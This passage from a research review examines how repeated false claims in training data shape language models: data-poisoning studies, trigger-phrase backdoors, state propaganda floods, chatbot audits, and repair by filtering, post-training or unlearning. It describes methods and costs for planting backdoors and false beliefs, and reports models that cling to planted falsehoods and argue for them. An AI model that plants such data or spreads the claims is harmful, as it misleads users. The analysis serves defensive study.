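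These shifts could change choices based on the model's answers even when the model still preferred the truth. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a player picked a country's capital from eight city cards. The player followed a fixed rule and relied only on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. With the smaller model, training on 500 false statements per fact changed the player's choice from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of these, the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Between two copies trained on true statements, the same change happened in about three games on average for facts of this kind.

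After 1,000 false statements per fact, the models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but the player picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained copies. Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because the false training also led the player to pick other wrong cities. So with this amount of false training, the direct answers could hardly get any worse, but performance on other tasks could still fall much further.

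None of this rules out real thresholds. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt transitions in what models learn as model size or the share of knowledge-rich text in the training mixture changes. It also reports a power-law relationship between model size and how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it. These results concern whether a model learns a fact at all, not which of two competing answers it prefers, but a model must also learn a false claim before that claim can compete with the true one. The first few flat-Earth pages in a large corpus might therefore have no lasting effect.

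### Doses that look tiny

A study in *Nature Medicine* by Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University found harm at a much lower dose of false text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes the study as a simulated attack in which the researchers planted false medical information in a popular training corpus.

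The corpus was the Pile, a widely used collection of text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of these fields with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

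The researchers then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data to look for a safe level. Even at 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. The researchers assessed harm by blinded clinical review, as Tian and Rizoiu note, so the reviewers didn't know which model had written each passage. Models trained on the unaltered corpus also make medical errors, so the planted text can't account for the whole 7%. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

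The 0.001% is a share of the entire corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with *Layer of Truth*, where a false share of 10% had only a small effect. If the 60 topics were equally common and documents were equally long, each topic would take up about 0.075% of the Pile. Misinformation concentrated on one topic would then be a little over 1% of the text about it. The false share on a specific question could be higher still, because most documents that mention a topic don't address a given false claim about it. NYU Langone gives the example of a made-up study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia. Few medical texts would say that this is dangerous, so the false share on that question could be high even though the planted text is a negligible part of the corpus.

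Tian and Rizoiu tested another low dose using real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. One hundred passages, or 1.76% of the training tokens, were enough to affect a model's accounts of the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, it wrote that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The corrected versions of the posts were in a separate training run, so nothing in the same run directly contradicted the claim.

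These models often kept the claim about arrests but not the number. When the researchers varied the two separately, models learned the claim about arrests from passages that said "arrests for arson", even if those passages gave the correct figure of 24. Texts that differ in their details can therefore reinforce the same false claim, and counting identical sentences would underestimate how often a model has seen it.

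Standard tests did not detect the damage in the medical study. The altered models scored about as well as the unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot, probably because such tests cover a whole field and a few altered topics have little effect on the average. Tian and Rizoiu found the same with MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions on many subjects. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 percentage points lower than a copy trained on true ones, a difference within the range of chance.

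TechSpot reports that the medical researchers also tried changing the prompts and further instruction tuning, but neither undid the effect. Checking the model's output against a database of verified medical relationships worked better. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the malicious content, according to NYU Langone. However, it only filters the output, without changing what the model has learned.

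### 250 documents at any size

The medical researchers estimated that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 false articles. They assumed that the amount of false text needed grows in proportion to the size of the training corpus.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption fails for a different kind of attack. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Most were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before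 meaningless text. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the rate of planted samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had seen. When they finetuned another model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

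The model needed more planted samples to learn the behavior when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts it processes before each adjustment. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behavior. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so gibberish followed it every time the model saw it in training. In the frequency calculation, the planted continuation has a frequency of 1 after the trigger, however much other text the corpus contains. Clean text never contradicts the planted documents, but it does contradict flat-Earth pages. The result therefore does not show that 250 flat-Earth pages could convince any model that the Earth is flat.

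Text about the planet's shape does contradict flat-Earth pages. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 texts saying that the Earth is round and 250 saying that it is flat, so 20% of them are false. A corpus 20 times as large with the same mix of ordinary text would have 20,000 accurate texts, and 250 false ones would be only 1.2% of the texts on the Earth's shape. It would take 5,000 false texts to bring the share back to 20%.

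The two cases are the ends of a range. If someone invents a claim about a village that no other page mentions, every text on the question gives the false answer, much as with the trigger. The number of instances would then matter more than their share of the texts on the question, because the model has no competing answer to overcome. Claims about an obscure medical procedure probably fall in between. The Earth's shape is near the other end, because a great many texts state or assume that the Earth is round.

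Even this distinction is an inference, because none of these experiments trained models of several sizes from scratch while independently varying the number of true and false texts. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of triggered behaviors. They also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by clean text. If so, a larger model might also need a smaller share of false text to learn an ordinary false claim, and the increase from 250 to 5,000 in the example above would be too large.

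The claim that each instance makes the problem worse is therefore most plausible when it refers to the probability of a false answer. Once the model has learned the flat-Earth claim at all, another flat-Earth page should on average make the false answer slightly more likely, provided the accurate text stays the same. The claim is often wrong about which answer the model gives, because most pages would leave its preferred answer unchanged, and a few would change it when the true and false answers were almost equally likely. If the corpus also gains accurate pages, the model could become less likely to call the Earth flat even while flat-Earth pages increase every year.

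## Floods of false claims on the real web

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, is one of the closest real counterparts to the flood in the flat-Earth example. It launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the network only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. NewsGuard cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024 from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that counted about 20,000 new articles every 48 hours. Few people read the sites, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably built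 to influence AI models.

The network has kept growing. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a later NewsGuard report, put the network's output at 6.3 million articles in 2025. These totals don't measure how often any one claim appears. NewsGuard had identified 207 false claims on the network by early 2025, and some are probably far more common than others.

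### Four audits of chatbots

In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Each chatbot got three prompts per claim: a neutral question about the claim, a prompt that assumed it was true, and a prompt that imitated a person trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. For example, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

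Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two cities, asking each question four times per chatbot and city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

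NewsGuard tested Claude again in April 2026, with newer claims. That July, the US broadcaster NPR ran a broader test with NewsGuard, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Audit | Claims | Chatbots and prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 that Pravda had spread | Ten chatbots; neutral, leading and malign prompts | 34% repeated the claim |
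| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions, three of them about widely debunked claims | Four chatbots; yes-or-no questions | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, 2026 | 10 pro-Kremlin claims | Claude only; neutral and leading prompts | 15% repeated the claim (20% with malign prompts) |
| NPR, 2026 | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | Six chatbots; neutral and leading prompts | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |

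Differences in design help explain the gap between 34% and 5%. Asking a chatbot "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" encourages it to accept the premise, while Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which encourages it to check. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberate attempts to make chatbots produce disinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

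The choice of claims can explain only part of the gap between the two audits. Five of the 13 questions in the reply came from NewsGuard's audit, and they produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers were among those 160, the rate would be 13%. The rest of the gap must come from wording, scoring, the selection of chatbots or changes to the chatbots between the audits. Neither study varied these separately. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, which makes its figure hard to check. Their own figure rests on only 13 questions, all asked on one day.

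### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly poor sources and uses them. In their audit, the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced 96 answers and no links to Pravda. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's questions or from questions about details that only Pravda had reported, such as 13 Pentagon-run weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

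That argument is weak if the share of false texts matters more than their number, as the experiments with controlled doses suggest. A flood would then have the most effect where little accurate text competes with it, so a successful flood would also produce links concentrated on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does so, because it republishes stories whether or not other media cover them. This is evidence about intent, and the articles could fill a data void even if nobody planned it.

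The data-void explanation also fits the links better than it fits the false answers, since Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), shows how much the choice of topic can matter. GDI commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The 70% rate comes from the hardest questions the researchers could find, while the 5% figure comes from a mixture of easy and hard ones. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users get false answers, because nobody chose the questions to match what people ask.

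### Learned in training or found by search

A false claim can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may have learned it in training, which changes the model's parameters, so the claim can affect any later answer. Or the chatbot may search the web while answering, copy text containing the claim into the model's context, and use it to write the answer. Searching doesn't change the parameters, so the claim doesn't affect the next conversation unless a search finds it again.

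The flat-Earth example is only about training. Repetition works differently in search, where one page can be enough if it ranks highly for the user's question. A large network of sites can still help by pushing its pages up the rankings or by covering questions that nobody else does. Viginum, the French agency that first identified the Pravda network, found that the network optimized its pages for search engines.

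Public discussion often confuses search with training. NewsGuard's report begins by describing an effort to infiltrate the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which means search, but later describes the danger as saturating training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions only training in its headline.

None of the four audits can show that a chatbot learned a claim in training. Alyukov and colleagues used chatbots connected to search engines and asked them to list their sources, and the chatbots in both 2026 tests also had web access. When an answer links to a Pravda article, search probably supplied the claim. When a false answer has no such link, the claim could have come from training or another page, or the model could have made it up. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, 56 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites,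 and some of those answers refuted the stories. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them had no link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots never cited sources, which explains some of these unlinked answers but cannot explain all of them.

The 2026 audits point more clearly to search. In mid-July, NPR asked about claims that first appeared between December and July, and the newest were too recent for a finished model to have learned in pretraining. In the April test, whenever Claude repeated a pro-Kremlin claim in response to an ordinary prompt, it cited Russian state-affiliated media. To detect the effect of training, auditors would have to turn search off and ask about claims old enough to be in the corpus. They would have to check correct answers the same way, because search can also correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

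Even with search, models can repeat a claim without saying where it came from. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organization. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin.

Pravda's articles may also reach training corpora through Wikipedia, a common source of training text. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited the network (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*). Some developers try to keep such material out, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes special filtering of Russian-language text for a multilingual model. But blocking known propaganda sites misses much of it. In *SWARM* (2026), 388 of 2,183 documents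 from search results supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of suspect domains missed 251 of the 388, and 69% of those 251 were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organizations or fact-checkers.

### State media in training corpora

The best evidence that a real flood has affected models through training concerns Chinese state media. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for long passages from these articles.

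They found matches in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a reader might not recognize the text in the rest as the government's.

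Chinese censorship also removes critical text. The state thus raises its share of the text on a topic both by adding its own version and by deleting others. TildeOpen's developers make a similar point about Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law punishes dissenting views.

To test whether the text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model originally trained on little Chinese, on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Each version then had standard post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but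 by less.

One of the questions was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web documents both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy. Search could not have caused this difference, because the researchers changed only the training text. But the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary pretraining, for the same reasons as in *Layer of Truth*.

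The companies behind commercial models don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues used language as an indirect test. If a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should have more influence on those answers. The team prompted GPT-3.5 with the same questions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared each pair of answers after translation into a single language. The assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was close to 50%.

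They then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorably models tended to describe its government in that language than in English. Solomon Messing, a coauthor, repeated the comparison for 38 countries using current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in different languages may hold different views for reasons other than state control. Language also doesn't always predict the direction of the effect. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian and found that the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted Russian disinformation least when prompted in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The Llama experiment is therefore stronger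 evidence that state media can shift a model, and the language comparisons make it plausible that this has happened in commercial products. Both mainly measure how favorable an answer is to a government, which is a looser test than whether the model asserts a specific falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat.

### Why chatbots do not say that the Earth is flat

Flat-Earth text is easy to find on the web, yet current chatbots don't normally assert that the Earth is flat. The most likely reason is that, unlike a data void, the subject has plenty of accurate text. So much of it states or assumes that the Earth is round that flat-Earth claims are probably a small share of the total. The well-known claims in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues are a milder example, since Pravda had spread them widely but reliable sources had also refuted them.

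Many pages that contain the words "the Earth is flat" also reject or mock the idea. If 10,000 pages in a corpus contain the sentence and 8,000 of them refute it, a search would find all 10,000, but at most 2,000 would assert the claim. The other 8,000 would belong with the accurate text, and a next-word predictor can learn from them that the sentence tends to follow phrases such as "some people still think" and that an objection tends to come next. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others have found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers about false claims, according to NPR. An obscure story about laboratories in Armenia may have no such articles to counter it.

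The size of these effects is uncertain. Measuring them would require counting matching pages, as Waight and colleagues did in CulturaX, and also sorting each page by whether it asserts, reports, refutes or jokes about the claim. Public chatbots' answers can't replace that count, because post-training and search may both have improved them.

On the real web, false claims that attract attention also attract refutations, so more flat-Earth pages would probably lead people to write more pages explaining why the Earth is round. The flood in the flat-Earth example would have to outgrow that response. A government that controls its country's media has an easier task because it can stop people from publishing refutations.

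## Why more instances make the repair harder

The flat-Earth passage includes a separate claim about repair: that each instance of the sentence in the pretraining corpus makes the error harder to fix. If so, a model that has read 9,020 flat-Earth texts should take more work to correct than one that has read 1,020. Fornasiere and colleagues refer to a fix in post-training, but developers have at least five options:

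- They can remove the false text from the corpus before pretraining. This prevents the error, but developers have to act before they have a model to test.
- They can add true text to the corpus. The false answer then becomes a smaller share of what the model reads about the question.
- They can post-train the model. This usually teaches general habits, such as refusing dangerous requests, but developers can also include examples about a particular error.
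- They can edit the model's parameters, also called its weights. An editing method finds the part of the network that links a subject to an answer and changes that link directly.
- They can use unlearning, which is further training that makes chosen answers less likely while practice on other material protects the model's remaining abilities. It removes an answer without necessarily supplying a better one.

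### Cleaning or diluting the corpus

The more "flat" texts are added, the more accurate a filter has to be to restore the original probability. The frequency calculation started with 980 "round" texts and 20 "flat" ones, which gave "flat" a probability of 0.02. If there are 1,020 "flat" texts, a filter has to remove 98% of them to get back to 20. If there are 9,020, it has to remove 99.8%. A filter that removed 98% of the 9,020 would leave about 180, and the probability of "flat" would be 0.16.

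Developers' usual filters aren't designed to detect false claims. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often text planted in website comment sections would reach a training corpus by replacing real comments in archived web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. That is about 0.13% of all pages, or roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large open corpus.

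Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate (7.2%), so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. When Graf and colleagues rewrote the text with a language model, as some developers do before training, about two-thirds of the planted claims remained. A filter built to find flat-Earth claims could do better, but it would also delete accurate text unless it could distinguish pages that assert the claim from pages that refute it.

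With f "flat" texts and r "round" ones, the best predictor gives "flat" a probability of p = f/(f + r). Lowering this to a chosen p by adding true text therefore requires a total of r = f(1 − p)/p "round" texts. For p = 0.02, that is 49 "round" texts for every "flat" one.

| "Flat" texts | "Round" texts needed for p(flat) = 0.02 | New "round" texts for p(flat) = 0.02 | New "round" texts for p(flat) = 0.5 |
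|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,020 | 49,980 | 49,000 | 40 |
| 9,020 | 441,980 | 441,000 | 8,040 |

The claim about repair is true here, since each additional false text requires another 49 true ones to offset it, even though it does less damage than the one before. The number of true texts needed also depends on the goal. A developer who only wanted to keep the probability from rising above 0.90 would need about one new true text for every nine new false ones.

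The calculation assumes that the true texts are of the same kind as the false ones, since encyclopedia entries wouldn't change what the model predicts in a forum post.

Adding good examples can even strengthen a bad effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was an outdated bird name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such bird names can make a model write like someone from the 19th century. This model did so in only 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the name Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests with other names, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

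Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contained the name, the model couldn't tell whether it mattered, and that the added examples provided the contrast. This was finetuning, and it changed a style rather than a factual claim. But if every flat-Earth page contained the same slogan, adding accurate pages without it might likewise teach a model to say "flat" whenever the slogan appears. The model would still answer ordinary questions correctly, so developers could easily miss the problem.

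### What post-training leaves behind

Developers who don't know about a planted claim have to rely on their usual post-training to remove it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether post-training removes such claims. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. In one experiment, the planted text was chats in which an assistant gave wrong answers to factual comparisons or always preferred one product to another. The researchers then finetuned the models on examples of good answers and trained them to favor the better of two answers.

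After both stages, the models still preferred the planted answers more often than models trained on clean text did. The test questions covered the same comparisons but did not appear in the planted text. The largest model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states (Texas is about 1.6 times as large).

In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the models obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase, but the behavior did not measurably survive post-training. The post-training included safety examples that taught the opposite behavior, while nothing suggests that it included corrections to the planted comparisons. Post-training may therefore remove mainly what it targets. But Zhang and colleagues also say their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behavior properly.

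The experiments varied the share of planted text only for an attack that made the models write gibberish after a trigger. That attack survived post-training even when planted text was 0.001% of the corpus, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. These results don't show how the share of planted text affects whether a false claim survives post-training.

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favoring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. This text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Before post-training, the effect was about equally strong at every model size, particularly at the higher percentages. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million parameters or more.

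This is better news for developers, although even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and a preference between companies may be easier to change than a factual answer. All the models also got the same instruction tuning, so the experiment measures how much of the effect remains after a fixed amount of repair, while the claim is about how much repair it would take to remove the effect.

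Routine post-training also failed to undo the effects of scripted Chinese news and planted medical misinformation. But none of these studies aimed post-training at the planted claims, and there is some reason to think better-suited post-training could work without mentioning them. In the persona experiments, finetuning on true answers to some questions nearly doubled the share of truthful answers to unrelated ones. If a model has learned "flat" as something that unreliable sources say, training it to answer like a reliable source might correct it with little effort, however many unreliable pages it was trained on.

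### How firmly models hold planted claims

Slocum and colleagues planted false claims by training models on generated documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning, and then tested how firmly the models held the claims. For most tests they used Llama 3.3, a finished chat model with 70 billion parameters. They planted one claim at a time with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in the model's instructions and with editing the model's parameters using a method called AlphaEdit.

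The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic scientific or historical knowledge.

On indirect questions, such as the one about a bakery's maintenance budget, models usually relied on the planted claim after document finetuning or when the claim was in their instructions. Parameter editing did badly, often changing one aspect or consequence of a claim but not the rest. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help. If such an edit were used as a repair, it might change "flat" to "round" in direct answers but leave the sailing distances wrong. However, a repair could be easier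 than planting a false claim, because it would restore an answer that fits the rest of the corpus.

In one test, the researchers told each model that somebody had just finetuned it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Models finetuned on documents mostly kept to the false claim, and in the debates they often tried to persuade the other model. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often gave it up.

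Giving Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens for reasoning also had almost no effect on how often it kept the planted claim. In one case its reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F for cakes but still ended at 450°F. Prompting a model to reconsider is therefore not a dependable repair. However, the flat-Earth claim is about retraining, which none of these tests involved.

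To test the models' internal activity, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones. After document finetuning, the probe usually labeled the planted claim true and the real fact false. A stricter probe, also trained on examples of planted claims, could still identify most of them as false, but it failed on all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may be detecting some other difference, such as the many expressions of surprise in the generated documents.

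The least plausible claims did worst in all three kinds of test. The models used them less in practical tasks and gave them up more easily, and the probes more often identified them as false. Of the plausibility measures the researchers tried, the probability that the original model had given to the false answer best predicted success.

A flat Earth would be among the least plausible claims, so a finished model that had already learned the Earth's shape would probably not hold it firmly. In the flat-Earth example, though, the many flat-Earth pages are in the pretraining corpus. A claim is implausible to a model because the rest of its corpus contradicts it, and enough flat-Earth pages could weaken that contradiction. More instances could then make repair harder by turning a weakly held claim into a firmly held one. Slocum and colleagues started with finished models, so their experiments can't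 confirm this.

The experiments used between 500 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to adopt a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough to change most direct answers, but for the least plausible claims, adoption kept rising as more were added. For these claims, different documents also worked better than repeats. With the amount of training held constant, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the rate at which a model stated one such claim from 80% to 50%.

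Changing who appeared to make the claim, however, had no clear effect. Models adopted the claim about as readily from documents that named well-known institutions as from documents that named invented ones or none. This is a problem for repairing a model by teaching it to answer like a reliable source, which works only if the model has learned to associate the falsehood with unreliable sources.

### Common facts are harder to unlearn

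*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) directly tested whether how often a fact appears affects how hard it is to remove. The researchers trained small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. About a sixth of the biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. Once the models had learned to answer questions about the people, the researchers used unlearning to remove one kind of information at a time, such as each person's employer.

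In the smallest model, accuracy on the employer questions fell well below 20% for frequent and infrequent people alike. But when given the start of a biography to continue, the model still scored about 20 percentage points higher on naming the employer for frequent people. Larger models showed the same pattern, and also kept more of the information in their biographies after they had stopped answering questions about it. Training the models to reply "I don't know" worked even less well, since they could still complete almost every biography, frequent or not.

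The researchers then tried to remove true facts from OLMo-7B, a larger model with a public training corpus. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in the corpus, and compared common pairs with pairs that were at least 100 times rarer. Unlearning removed less of the common facts than of the rare ones for the same damage to the model's other abilities. In some cases the model stopped giving a common fact in its answers, but its score when asked whether the fact was true stayed at 99% or more of the original.

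Capitals that appear often also tend to belong to well-known countries, so frequency may not explain the whole difference in OLMo-7B. The invented biographies avoid this problem because the researchers chose which ones to repeat. However, Krishnan and colleagues removed true or invented facts that had no competing answer in the corpus, while repairing the flat-Earth error would move the model toward an answer that much of its corpus supports.

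*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) compares examples that appeared 1, 10 or 100 times in training. The repeated examples were harder to unlearn, but their overall trade-off was slightly better. Unlearning tended to go too far with rarer examples.

### What a targeted repair might cost

None of these studies directly tests whether more instances make the repair harder, which would require varying the number of texts that make a false claim and then measuring how much work it takes to correct the model. Krishnan and colleagues varied frequency and Graf and colleagues varied the dose, but both then applied a fixed repair. Churina and colleagues found in *Layer of Truth* that activation patching restored fewer true answers when a model preferred the false answer more strongly, but that method requires an unaltered copy of the model.

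A direct test would be to train several models on corpora with different numbers of flat-Earth texts, then count how many corrective examples each model needs before it stops outputting "flat" and gives correct sailing distances.

Even if the result supports the claim, developers may have little to worry about. Suppose each corrective example in post-training lowers the log-odds of "flat" by the same amount. To return to a probability of 0.02, the log-odds must fall by 3.9 in a model trained on 1,020 "flat" texts and by 6.1 in one trained on 9,020. Almost nine times as many false texts would then require only 56% more corrective examples, whereas diluting them in the corpus would take nine times as many new true texts. It is unknown whether real post-training behaves this way.

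The experiments that planted falsehoods also suggest that a targeted repair could take little training and little money, because developers could use the same methods to plant the truth. Churina and colleagues changed answers that a model had learned from its original corpus with about 1,000 steps of further training, and Slocum and colleagues did so with a few million tokens. Generating 40,000 documents about one claim cost Slocum and colleagues about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

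The documents would have to be varied. When the researchers planted a claim using paraphrases of a single description, the model's direct answers changed about as much as they did with varied documents, but the model used the claim much less in other tasks.

This kind of training can also make a model bring up the subject too often. After training on documents about an ALS drug, a model mentioned the drug when asked how US regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem.

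A developer can make such a repair only for a claim it knows the model has wrong. A false claim is easier to notice when it is repeated more often, so more instances could make it easier to find the claims that need repair. The obscure claims that fill data voids may be harder to repair because a developer is less likely to think to test for them.

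## What a source-attributed record contains

Contextualization would change flat-Earth pages before a model learns from them, whereas post-training can correct the model only afterward. A record that somebody made a claim can be true even if the claim is false, as the Ptolemy example from Fornasiere and colleagues shows.

This also works for statements that are open to dispute rather than false. Suppose an engineering team uses Newton's laws to calculate a satellite's path. People may disagree about whether the team should have included corrections from relativity, but anyone can confirm from the team's report that it used Newton's laws. If the satellite then strays from the predicted path, the report helps explain why.

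Bengio (2025), in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, called such data "truthified" and distinguished "X is true" from "someone wrote X." In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

### Two kinds of record

According to the definition, the training data consists of separate records, and the wording of each record marks it as exactly one of two kinds:

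- A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act states that a named agent uttered something. It includes the source, the venue and the time, and it may identify the utterance as a claim about the world.

Text counts as a communication act unless it is a direct measurement or a proven statement. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio classed tweets, and even claims in scientific papers, as communication acts.

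The model may train only on such records, so Bengio and colleagues would not build it from an existing language model, which has already learned from raw text. They think experiments starting from one could still provide evidence about the method.

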